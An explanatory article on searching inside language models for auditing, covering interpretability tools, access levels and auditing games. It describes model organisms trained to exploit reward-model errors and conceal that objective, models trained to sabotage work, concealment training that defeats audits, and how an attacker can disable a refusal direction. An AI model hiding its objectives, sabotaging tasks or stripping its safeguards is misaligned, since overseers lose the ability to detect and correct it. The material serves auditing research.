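# Automated search inside AI models for auditing and for attack

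## What it means to search inside a model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. A chatbot user sees only the input and output text. The steps in between are arithmetic on stored numbers, and anyone who has the model itself can record that arithmetic, alter it, or run software that searches it for something specific.

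Auditors and attackers can both use such a search. An auditor wants to find flaws that ordinary conversation does not reveal, such as a hidden objective or a backdoor (a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger). An attacker wants to get past the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Both draw on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks' internal computations relate to their behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the need for it to the fact that people choose how a model learns but not what it learns.

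### Weights, activations and gradients

A network with two inputs, two intermediate values and one output is large enough to show what there is to search. Let the inputs be x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and let the network compute:

h₁ = 1·x₁ + 1·x₂ = 3

h₂ = 1·x₁ − 1·x₂ = 1

y = 0.5·h₁ − 1·h₂ = 0.5

The weights are the six multipliers: 1, 1, 1, −1, 0.5 and −1. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The activation at the middle layer is the pair (3, 1), and a different input would produce a different pair. A gradient is a list of the rates at which y changes as each input or weight changes. For the inputs it is (−0.5, 1.5), so raising x₂ from 1 to 1.1 raises y by 0.15, from 0.5 to 0.65. For the multiplier 0.5, the rate is 3, so changing that multiplier to 0.6 raises y from 0.5 to 0.8.

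Real models have billions of weights and put non-linear steps between the sums, but they contain the same three kinds of number. In a transformer, the design behind current chat models, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. At each token position, this total is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Most tools for reading a model are meant to explain the list at one layer and one position.

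### Levels of access

How much of this a person can see or change depends on their access. The narrowest level is chat, where the tester sends messages and reads replies. Raw text completion allows a little more. A chat service wraps each message in a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. With raw completion, the tester writes the template too, and can let the model take over at any point, even in the middle of the user's turn. This can help a lot. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested three kinds of model that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to keep a secret. For all three, the best method that didn't use the model's internals was to have the model finish the user's turn from an opening such as "The secret is".

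With the next level of access, the tester sees the score of each candidate token as well as the token the model produced. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses these scores to compare a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Some commercial services return only the top few scores. With only five per step, the two models' lists may share almost no tokens, which leaves little to compare.

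A developer has access to all the internals of its own models, in addition to the scores. Everyone else has the same access to an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights.

The terms for these levels of access are not settled. Black-box access usually means inputs and outputs only, and white-box access means the ability to read or change weights, activations or gradients. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds a grey-box class between the two, which includes some of what others would call white-box.

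| Level | What it allows | Class in Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Send messages, read replies | Black-box |
| Raw text completion | Write any part of the transcript and let the model continue it | No separate entry |
| Token probabilities | See the scores of possible next tokens | Grey-box |
| Reading activations | Record what a layer computes | Grey-box |
| Changing activations | Overwrite or add to what a layer computes | White-box |
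| Gradients | Compute how an output depends on inputs, activations or weights | White-box |
| Changing weights | Retrain or edit the model | Grey-box for fine-tuning on one's own data, white-box with one's own training objective |

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating incidents after they happen, defines the access levels differently. Its grey-box investigator is typically a company that deploys someone else's model and has the logs, system prompts and records of tool calls, but no access to the model's internals. Its white-box investigator has the training data as well as the weights. A claim that an audit had "grey-box access" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the auditor could do. Most third-party evaluations are still black-box, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), so this ambiguity often does not arise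 in practice. An outside evaluator of a closed model can seldom use any tool that needs activations.

### Reading, intervening, optimising

Given access to the internals, there are three different things to do with them, and they support different conclusions.

Reading means recording numbers inside the model without changing it. In the toy network, it yields the pair (3, 1). A common way to read a real model is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text, such as its sentiment, from the activations. An accurate probe shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a powerful enough probe may be computing the property itself.

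Intervening means changing a number mid-computation and observing the output. Setting h₂ to 0 in the toy network raises y from 0.5 to 1.5, so h₂ was lowering the output. In a real model, researchers often copy part of an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output changes to match. Intervening provides evidence about cause, which reading alone cannot. A null result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because if removing some information leaves the behaviour intact, the model may have another way to produce it.

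Optimising means choosing a target and following gradients towards it by adjusting either an input or the weights. An auditor might search for an input that brings out a suspected behaviour, or fine-tune the model to see whether a concealed ability surfaces. Charnock and colleagues value fine-tuning for this because it gives a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do. An attacker can run the same kind of search to make a safeguard fail. Optimisation may reach the target with an input no real user would type, so the auditor still has to judge how far the finding applies to the model in use.

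### Tools for reading an activation

The simplest reading tool is the **logit lens**, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. At its last step a language model multiplies the final activation by a matrix, W_U, to get a score (a logit) for every token. The logit lens applies the same matrix too early, to the activation h at some intermediate layer ℓ:

logits_ℓ = W_U · h_ℓ

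The result is a ranking of the tokens the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model reads the sequence A B C A B. The token C might enter the top twenty at layer 6 and rank first by the end. The method takes almost no compute. Its weakness is that the matrix fits the format of the last layer, and middle layers may arrange their information quite differently. The method's output is also limited to single tokens.

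A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) starts from a different difficulty. Individual numbers in an activation rarely stand for one thing, and the usual explanation is that models pack in more features (patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts) than they have numbers to hold them. An SAE is a small network that tries to unpack them. Its encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list z, nearly all zeros, and its decoder D rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

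‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the rebuilding error and the second, the sum of the sizes of the entries in z, puts a price λ on activity. Suppose the decoder has three directions available, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation (3, 4) as 3 of the first plus 4 of the second, at a price of 7λ, or as 5 of the third alone, at a price of 5λ. Both are exact, so training favours the single feature.

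An SAE produces a set of unnamed directions, called features. A person or program then has to read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and guess what it represents. In a badly tuned SAE, 10 to 50 per cent of the features may never activate. A good reconstruction score doesn't prove that the SAE has found the features the model computes with, because a different set of features may reproduce the same activations.

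An **activation oracle** answers questions about an activation in plain English. It is a language model that Karvonen and colleagues fine-tune to accept another model's activations as part of its prompt. The prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, and after the oracle's second layer the researchers add the foreign activation v to whatever activation h the oracle has at the placeholder:

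h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Scaling v to the same length as h gives activations from different layers a comparable strength. Training uses about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a system prompt whose content the researchers know, yes-or-no classification of texts, and prediction of the words just before or after the place the activation came from. For a model with 8 billion weights, training takes about ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

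The test is whether the oracle can report information that is not in the text. One group of models produced hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. On another secret the margin was small, 59% against 52%, and on one of the three secrets black-box prompting still did better.

Oracles also make things up. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists false statements, answers too vague to refute, and a subtler fault called text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and gives an answer that any reader of the text could have given. Better training data and activations from several layers, among other changes, raised the oracles' benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but the paper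 reports that they still hallucinate frequently. On a version of the secret-word task, asking repeatedly and keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but discarded four cases in five.

### Natural language autoencoders, and why a low loss is not the truth

An oracle needs a question, and a question can suggest its own answer. The **natural language autoencoder** (NLA) does without one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models as a pair, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation h and writes a short text z about it. The second, the reconstructor (AR), receives only that text and outputs an activation. Training minimises the reconstruction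 loss

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one, averaged over many activations and many sampled texts. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a smaller error as its reward, because the error reaches it only through the words it happened to sample.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/V, where V is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. If V is 0.5 and L is 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. Their NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

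The 0.7 measures how well the activations are reconstructed, not how accurate the descriptions are. The loss only compares activations with activations, so it doesn't depend on what the text means. If the verbalizer wrote "violin" for one region of activation space and "harbour" for another, and the reconstructor learned the code, the loss would be low even though the descriptions were worthless. Something close to this happened in early experiments, when some runs decayed into garbled text while the fraction of variance explained kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now first train the pair on readable summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and add a penalty that limits how far training can shift the verbalizer's output. They also checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction quality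 dropped only slightly, so most of the information the reconstructor uses seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The explanations are readable, but they make false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat through training while reconstruction improved. Typically, the theme is right but the detail is wrong. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for example, an NLA named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. Deleting true claims from an explanation damages reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect is too noisy to show whether any one claim is true. A person can check claims about the input by reading the text, but cannot check claims about what the model is planning or suspecting that way. The researchers trust themes over particulars, give more weight to a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens,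 and confirm anything important by another method.

### Steering vectors

One such method is to push the model and see what happens. A **steering vector** is the mean activation on one set of prompts minus the mean activation on a contrasting set. Take two formal prompts with activations (4, 3) and (2, 1), and two casual ones with (1, 3) and (1, −1). The means are (3, 2) and (1, 1), so the steering vector is

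v = (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 1)

Suppose a new prompt produces the activation (1, 2). Adding v gives (3, 3), adding half of v gives (2, 2.5), and the later layers compute from the changed values. If v has captured formality, the reply should be more formal. The same vector can also be used to measure formality. Multiplying the activation by v entry by entry and summing the products gives 4 before v is added and 9 after.

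The averaging is supposed to cancel everything the two sets have in common, but any unnoticed difference between them remains. If the formal prompts were also longer, for example, v also partly represents length. Perhaps for reasons like this, vectors that work on one set of prompts often do worse on related ones, so Barez and colleagues treat successful steering only as evidence of causal influence.

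NLAs offer a second way to make such a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took an explanation which suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme on "rabbit" and rewrote it to be about a mouse. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then tended to rhyme on "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time and some of the verses were odd.

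### From manual inspection to agents

For a long time, people searched models by hand. According to Barez and colleagues' history, Zeiler and Fergus in 2014 made pictures of what the parts of an image classifier respond to, and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the later ones. A year later, Karpathy and colleagues inspected the neurons of a text model and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Inspection by hand does not scale to millions of features. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used language models to label neurons. One model reads the texts that most strongly activate a neuron and proposes a description, and another uses the description to predict how active the neuron will be on new text. The description is scored by how well the predictions match the neuron's actual activity. By mid-2024, researchers had applied SAEs to models with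 billions of weights, which gave them far more features to label. Most recently, language models have also begun to choose what to examine. An auditing agent is a language model that investigates another model with a set of tools and decides which tool to use next.

The agent works in a loop. Suppose it suspects that a model treats men and women differently while claiming not to, a case that Barez and colleagues sketch. The agent hypothesizes that the model infers the user's gender and acts on it. It then calls a tool, perhaps a probe, to check whether gender can be decoded from the activations on a neutral prompt. If so, it tests the hypothesis on behaviour, either by comparing replies to prompts that differ only in gender cues or by steering along the probe's direction. If a result is negative, it forms a new hypothesis. When it has enough evidence, it writes a report. Fraser-Taliente and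 colleagues built an agent that works this way. Its tools include conversation, an SAE, an NLA and a search of the training data, and its run ends when it submits its findings.

The prompting step matters because the reading tools are unreliable in the ways already described, and an agent that went straight from an NLA's text to its report would pass the confabulations along. Choosing where to look also matters, because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes reading every position impractical in transcripts longer than roughly ten thousand tokens. Automation also adds the risk that a single explainer model will repeat one systematic error across every feature it labels, whereas different human investigators make somewhat different mistakes.

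### The dual-use question

These methods work the same way for auditors and attackers. Refusal, for instance, depends largely on one direction in activation space. Once an auditor has located that direction, they can check whether it still works after an update, while an attacker who can change activations or weights can disable it. Barez and colleagues call interpretability techniques inherently dual-use for this reason, but argue for responsible deployment and disclosure rather than restrictions on the research.

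That a technique could serve both sides is easy to establish and does not settle much. The useful quantity is uplift, the improvement over the same person working without the technique:

auditor's uplift = rate of finding the flaw with the search − rate without it

attacker's uplift = attack success rate with the search − rate without it

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what its safeguards should prevent. To show how much a tool helps an attacker or an auditor, a success rate has to be compared with the rate without the tool, given the same time, budget and skill. The rate without the tool has to come from the best alternative that person really has. If an attacker can already strip the safeguards from an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, a precise map of the refusal mechanism may add very little. Likewise, the NLA may add very little if an auditor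 can already get a hidden objective out of a model by having it complete the user's turn.

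## Auditing games on a model with one hidden objective

Measuring how often an auditor succeeds requires knowing the right answer in advance. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw, and run auditing games, in which investigators who do not know the flaw try to find it. A good deal of the evidence on white-box auditing comes from a single model organism. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams of researchers to work out what the objective was. AI agents have since played the same game in two further studies, with different tools and rather different results.

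### Training a model to please its grader

The objective came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common step in making a chatbot. Developers train a reward model to imitate human judgements of quality, then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chatbot can earn a high score by exploiting them.

Marks and colleagues invented 52 such errors. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even for an omelette, and lower scores to replies that advise seeing a doctor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training. The first used synthetic documents about a made-up University of Oxford paper, which listed the 52 errors as biases common to all reward models. These documents gave the model information about the biases but no reason to act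 on them. The second stage taught it to exploit 47 of the 52 in its replies.

The researchers held back the other five as a test. The model exploited biases it had never practised, which a model that had learned only 47 separate habits should not have done. Only the belief that reward models rate them highly links the 52 behaviours, so Marks and colleagues concluded that the model does whatever it believes a reward model will score highly. "Objective" here means that pattern of generalisation and does not imply that the model has desires.

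At first, the model readily admitted that it was trying to get a high score. The researchers therefore trained it never to give that reason, in part by teaching it that reward models penalize such admissions, which made concealment another way to get a high score.

### Four human teams

The people who trained the model worked behind an information barrier. The auditing teams had varying levels of access to the model, and all but one could also see a representative sample of its training data. After a period of open-ended investigation, the organisers showed each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and other things the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to say that the model had learned to exploit errors in reward models, and had to identify the biases.

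Three teams won. The team without the training data lost.

The teams noticed many oddities in ordinary conversation with the model but could explain few of them. For instance, when the model put chocolate in a sushi recipe, it said that this added depth of flavour. When asked to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Some auditors wrote the start of the model's reply themselves, as private notes on what to leave out, and the model's continuation sometimes mentioned reward models. These were good hints, but the breakthrough was finding the very small part of the training data that described the biases. A team that had found those documents could read the list of biases in them, or ask the model to recite everything it could about reward-model bias.

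So the game mostly tested whether people could find the right documents. The scores alone are weak evidence even for that, because if one of the four teams fails at random, there is a one in four chance that it is the team without data. The winners' methods are better evidence, since they relied on the documents. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, partly because a real model's flaw may not come from a small set of documents.

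### What the sparse autoencoder added

On the best-performing team, one researcher used an SAE to find the documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One of these features responded most strongly to training texts about reward-model biases.

As a control, the researchers tried semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query and uses nothing from inside the model under audit. With the same sentence as the query, it found the incriminating documents equally well. So although the SAE had seemed to extract knowledge that the model had but would not state, its added benefit in this use was about zero for an auditor who has the training data.

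The SAE did better than semantic search in a different comparison, in which the auditor has only the chocolate omelette recipe and wants to know why the model wrote it. Semantic search with the recipe as the query returns more recipes. The SAE features active while the model writes the recipe include some for reward-model biases as well as some for cooking. By switching the bias features on and off, the researchers showed that these features caused the chocolate to appear, which searching documents can't establish. But the researchers already knew which features to look for, unlike an auditor in the middle of a game.

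The study also found some simple black-box methods. The model had learned to hide its objective when speaking as the assistant, but this training carried over only partly to other roles. When the model wrote the user's turns as well as its own, the "user" sometimes asked pointed questions about reward models. Third-person sampling worked better. In this method, the tester has the model continue a passage about an assistant with strange habits, from a phrase such as "The root cause of these behaviors is that". *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that Marks and colleagues got information about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples with the user's role and 11.4% with the third-person text.

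Those rates depend on how thoroughly the trainers taught the model to hide its objective. Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the organism from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and had Claude invent ways to get it to confess. They then trained the model, in those same conversations, to prefer answers that hid the objective over answers that revealed it. Confessions fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner already knew the secret, and both role-based methods also stopped working.

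The replication also included a small test of an SAE that, unlike the one in the original game, had never seen the synthetic documents. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn, Sheshadri and colleagues found one that was active where the model exploited a bias, such as by quoting a country's population, adding needless decimal places or recommending films. It was also active on mentions of the fictitious Oxford study. In the original Llama model, though, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so someone who did not know the answer could easily dismiss it as irrelevant. Sheshadri and colleagues ran no auditing game, so they could not tell whether the feature would have helped an auditor.

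### Agents in place of the teams

Human auditors can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Four teams are also too few to show what any one tool contributes. In July 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, addressed both problems by having an AI agent investigate instead. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Researchers can rerun such an agent as often as they like, with no memory of earlier runs and with or without a given tool.

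Under realistic conditions, a single run found the hidden objective 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on an early hypothesis for the rest of the run. Bricken and colleagues therefore ran many agents in parallel and had an outer agent pool their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Boyer, 2025), a set of reading-group notes on the study, the outer agent started from ten reports and each run took three to eight hours. Pooling is a natural remedy for fixation because agents that start separately may get stuck on different ideas.

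The agents' success depended mainly on interpretability tools and semantic search. Boyer's reading is that an agent needed one or the other, but the SAE results suggest that the two were not independent routes to the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Bricken's agents could win with an SAE trained on the organism's own training data, but failed with one trained on a corpus that lacked the synthetic documents. Both tools seem to have worked by leading the agent back to the same documents, much as they had for the human teams.

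The 13% may also be too high, because Bricken and colleagues used this same game both to develop and to test their agent. They took precautions against overfitting but warn that the results may be unrepresentative.

### Auditing without the training data

By May 2026, the open question was whether any tool could find the objective in the model itself, with no documents to search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with their NLA, the pair of models that turns an activation into text and back. They reused the Haiku organism and trained both an NLA and an SAE on generic text with none of the synthetic documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original paper.

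Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the hidden motivation in 12 to 15% of runs, while agents without one succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to show a quirk, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and ran the NLA over the reply. It found explanations that attributed the behaviour to known reward-model biases, most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn.

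This is a clear improvement of roughly ten percentage points, though the agent still fails in at least 85% of runs. The gain came because agents with an NLA more often connected the odd behaviours they found to the underlying cause, although they did not find significantly more of them. The SAE did not reliably help in any configuration. It had features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general.

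Access to the training data changed the results in a way that would have been hard to predict from the human game. When agents had all the data, NLAs still raised the success rate. When they had only the pretraining data, which contained the synthetic documents, plain search did well by itself and the NLA was close to a distraction. Agents with only the pretraining data also did better than agents with all of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this to the agent's strong prior that misalignment comes from the later stages of training, which leads it to search mostly in data from those stages when it has them.

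The 12 to 15% is not directly comparable to Bricken's 13%, because the auditor model, the software around it and the grading all differ. In the NLA study, Claude Opus 4.6 graded each report, which counted as a success if it established that the audited model knew about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. The researchers had found that Bricken's grader gave too little credit for evidence from the model's internals, so they added a clause to credit it. The change is reasonable, since an auditor without the data has no other evidence to offer, but it favours the kind of tool under test. Two researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader agreed with them, then froze the rubric before scoring all the runs.

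The choice of layer also mattered. The NLA that worked read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but never the reward model. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would have no earlier research to guide the choice of layer.

The NLA's uplift also depends on how good the best alternative is. Third-person sampling had produced mentions of reward-model bias in 11.4% of samples from the original organism, and a sample takes a few seconds, while an agent's run can take hours. The auditor would still have to pick the right completion out from about eight plausible wrong ones, so a mention in one sample isn't a win. Even so, an agent that routinely used the technique on each quirk it found might do much better than 3%, which would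 make the NLA's uplift smaller. The technique stops working on a model with more thorough concealment training, like the Llama replication.

### What happens over twenty runs

A success rate of 13.5%, the middle of the range for agents with an NLA, sounds poor. But agents are cheap to rerun. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

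1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.135 and n = 20, this is 1 − 0.865²⁰ = 1 − 0.055, or about 94.5%. The same formula gives the other figures in this table:

| Success rate of one run | Chance of at least one correct report in 20 | Average number of correct reports in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (upper limit without an NLA) | 46% | 0.6 |
| 12% | 92% | 2.4 |
| 13.5% | 94.5% | 2.7 |
| 15% | 96% | 3.0 |

Repeated runs also help the agent without an NLA. In a single run, the agent with an NLA is at least four times as likely to succeed, but across 20 runs the ratio can fall to about two.

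The larger difficulty is that the auditor now has 20 reports, of which about 17 are wrong. Unlike the grader in the game, a real auditor doesn't know the answer, and voting won't help much. Correct reports are a small minority, so the right answer can get the most votes only if the wrong reports disagree with one another, and agents that share a prior about where misalignment comes from may well make the same mistake. Bauer and colleagues' filter for activation oracles, which kept only answers that at least eight of ten samples agreed on, would discard the right answer almost every time.

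Testing the reports is more promising than counting them. If the model exploits whatever errors it believes reward models make, telling it about a newly invented error should change its behaviour. A report that the model likes chocolate would not predict that change. Marks and colleagues used new errors in this way to check what their model organism had learned. Checking 20 hypotheses this way is much easier than coming up with the right one, provided that the reports are specific enough to predict something and the model does not behave differently when tested.

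Automated auditors have already lost correct findings when compiling their overall reports. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. They added two benign models and ran an automated auditor that held about 2,100 conversations. The auditor almost always flagged the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, but it identified only one of the three saboteurs in its overall report. All five models misbehaved erratically, which obscured the clear cases. A human researcher who read the highest-scoring conversations correctly classified all five models within two hours.

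The agent that pooled runs may also have sometimes seen the right answer without recognising it, which would partly explain why it succeeded only 42% of the time. As a rough comparison, if ten independent reports each had a 13% chance of being right, at least one would be right 75% of the time. The pooling agent did much worse than that, even though it could investigate further.

The calculation also assumes that runs are independent. This is fairly safe for repeated runs on this one organism, because each agent starts fresh and the success rate is known. The assumption fails for a new model, whose success rate is unknown. Suppose the tools work in 27% of runs on half of all flawed models and never work on the other half. The average success rate is still 13.5%, but twenty runs would find the flaw in 99.8% of the first group and none of the second, or about 50% of all flawed models instead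 of 94.5%.

The success rate could realistically be zero. All 20 agents would read the same layer through the same NLA, so if that layer contains nothing about the objective, every run will miss it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model with a backdoor cannot describe its own trigger, in which case no number of NLA explanations would reveal it. An auditor with a budget for 20 runs would therefore do better to vary the layer, tool and auditor model than to repeat the same setup.

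### From one planted objective to unplanted ones

All of these results concern one objective, planted in one way. More runs would make the estimated success rate for this model more precise, but they wouldn't show how much the rate varies between models, so later benchmarks such as AuditBench use many target models.

A particular worry is that the NLA agents, which won without seeing the synthetic documents, may still have depended on the model having seen them. The documents described the objective in plain English, with a title and a university attached, and NLA explanations sometimes named the Oxford study. The NLA also began as a copy of the organism, so its weights carried traces of the documents even though its training text did not. That setup is fair, since a developer auditing its own model would do the same. But a model that learned to please its graders through ordinary reinforcement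 learning might never have read a description of what it was doing.

The training method can also affect how well the tools work. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) studied 80 published organisms, each with a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to buy a car. The originals had learned from example answers. They had lost some general chat ability, and their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the base model's. Wang and colleagues retrained each organism from the same starting model to follow the same rule, but used pairs of better and worse answers. This largely repaired both problems. The logit lens's usefulness for recovering the rule improved most where retraining restored the most general ability. In a second set of 19 organisms, the logit lens's success correlated at 0.76 with the model's score on a general knowledge test.

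Clumsy training can therefore make a flaw harder to read, but it can also make it easier, because narrow fine-tuning may leave traces of its subject in the activations even when the model processes unrelated text. Wang and colleagues found such traces in organisms trained on synthetic documents, and the Haiku organism was trained on synthetic documents too. By Wang and colleagues' tally, Marks and colleagues reported how often it showed the planted behaviour, but not how much training had changed its general abilities or its activations. It is unknown whether the Haiku organism is an unusually easy or hard target.

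Results on unplanted behaviour are less encouraging. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd model behaviours that nobody had trained in. For example, Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An agent then had to predict from the transcript whether an edit like this would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs did not improve its predictions over reading the transcript alone. This held for both target models and for predictors from three developers. The tools usually detected both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. When an edit changed the behaviour, NLA outputs included the causal link in only 0.6% of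 cases.

This doesn't refute the auditing game. None of these models was hiding anything, so the transcript already held much of what the predictor needed, whereas an NLA is most useful when the text leaves something out. The task was also to predict the effect of an edit, not to find a motive. But the contrast does show that success at finding a planted objective doesn't establish success at explaining models in general. Neither experiment tests whether NLAs can uncover a concealed objective that nobody planted. Pre-release audits, such as Anthropic's use of NLAs on Claude Opus 4.6, come closer, but the auditors have no known answer to check their findings against.

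The game is more reliable as a guide to how much a clean audit should reassure anyone. If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the method never raises a false alarm, one clean run with a 13.5% detection rate lowers that estimate only to 8.8%. Twenty clean runs would lower it to 0.6% if the detection rate were the same for every flawed model. If the tools could not detect half of all hidden objectives, twenty clean runs would lower it only to 5.3%, and more runs would hardly reduce it further.

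## Comparisons of audit tools across many models

A tool that finds a planted objective in one model may fail on another. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) compares tools across 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, with the same AI agent using different tools to audit each model. The results are not very encouraging for interpretability, because the three best tools were all black-box and white-box tools helped mainly on the models that were easiest to audit. Other comparisons report anything from a large white-box benefit to none, and much of the disagreement is about whether planted flaws are a fair test.

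### The AuditBench models and agent

The main models all start from Llama 3.3 70B, and each has one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every reply, while others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model favours Russia's interests when it discusses foreign policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

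The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model trained on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trained on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which it showed the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models confessed when asked. According to the team's summary, transcript-trained models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and document-trained models on about 51%. The researchers therefore collected confessions, had another model rewrite them to remove the revealing parts, and trained on the result. The lighter version of this training uses only the cleaned-up replies. The heavier version, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also trains the model on the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and it reduced confessions to 1 or 2%. Combining fourteen behaviours with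 two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them gives 56 models.

The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In all 13 configurations, it can chat with the target and write the target's system prompt. One configuration offers nothing else, and each of the other 12 adds a single tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the auditor must submit ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any of them describes the planted behaviour. The benchmark has 16 runs for each of the 56 models in each configuration, so each configuration's overall success rate is based on 896 runs, and there are 11,648 runs in total.

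### Which tools helped

| Tool added to chat | Access | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without scaffolding | Black-box | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
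| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The top three techniques are simple. Text completion has the target model continue raw text with no chat format, user sampling has it write the user's turn, and prefilling supplies the first words of its reply. In the scaffolded versions, a second model writes varied prompts for the technique, runs the target on all of them and gives the agent the results. The same techniques gave no benefit without scaffolding, so the gain must come from the number and variety of the prompts. Some of it may also come from extra computation, because the second model's tokens do not count towards the agent's 25,000.

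There were five white-box tools: an SAE, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target. The table gives the change in success rate relative to chat alone:

| How the behaviour was planted | Lighter concealment training | KTO concealment training |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) | −3.5 points |
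| Transcripts | Within 1 point of zero | −3.8 points |

Each of the four groups contains 14 models, so the average effect of a white-box tool over the whole benchmark was roughly zero. Even the gain of 6.7 points may come from a few behaviours. On one document-trained model, which is sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone succeeded in 1 run of 16 and activation oracles in 14. Each tool had 224 runs per group, so those 13 extra successes alone add 5.8 points to the group average. Still, oracles did better than chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours, so the benefit was not confined to one model.

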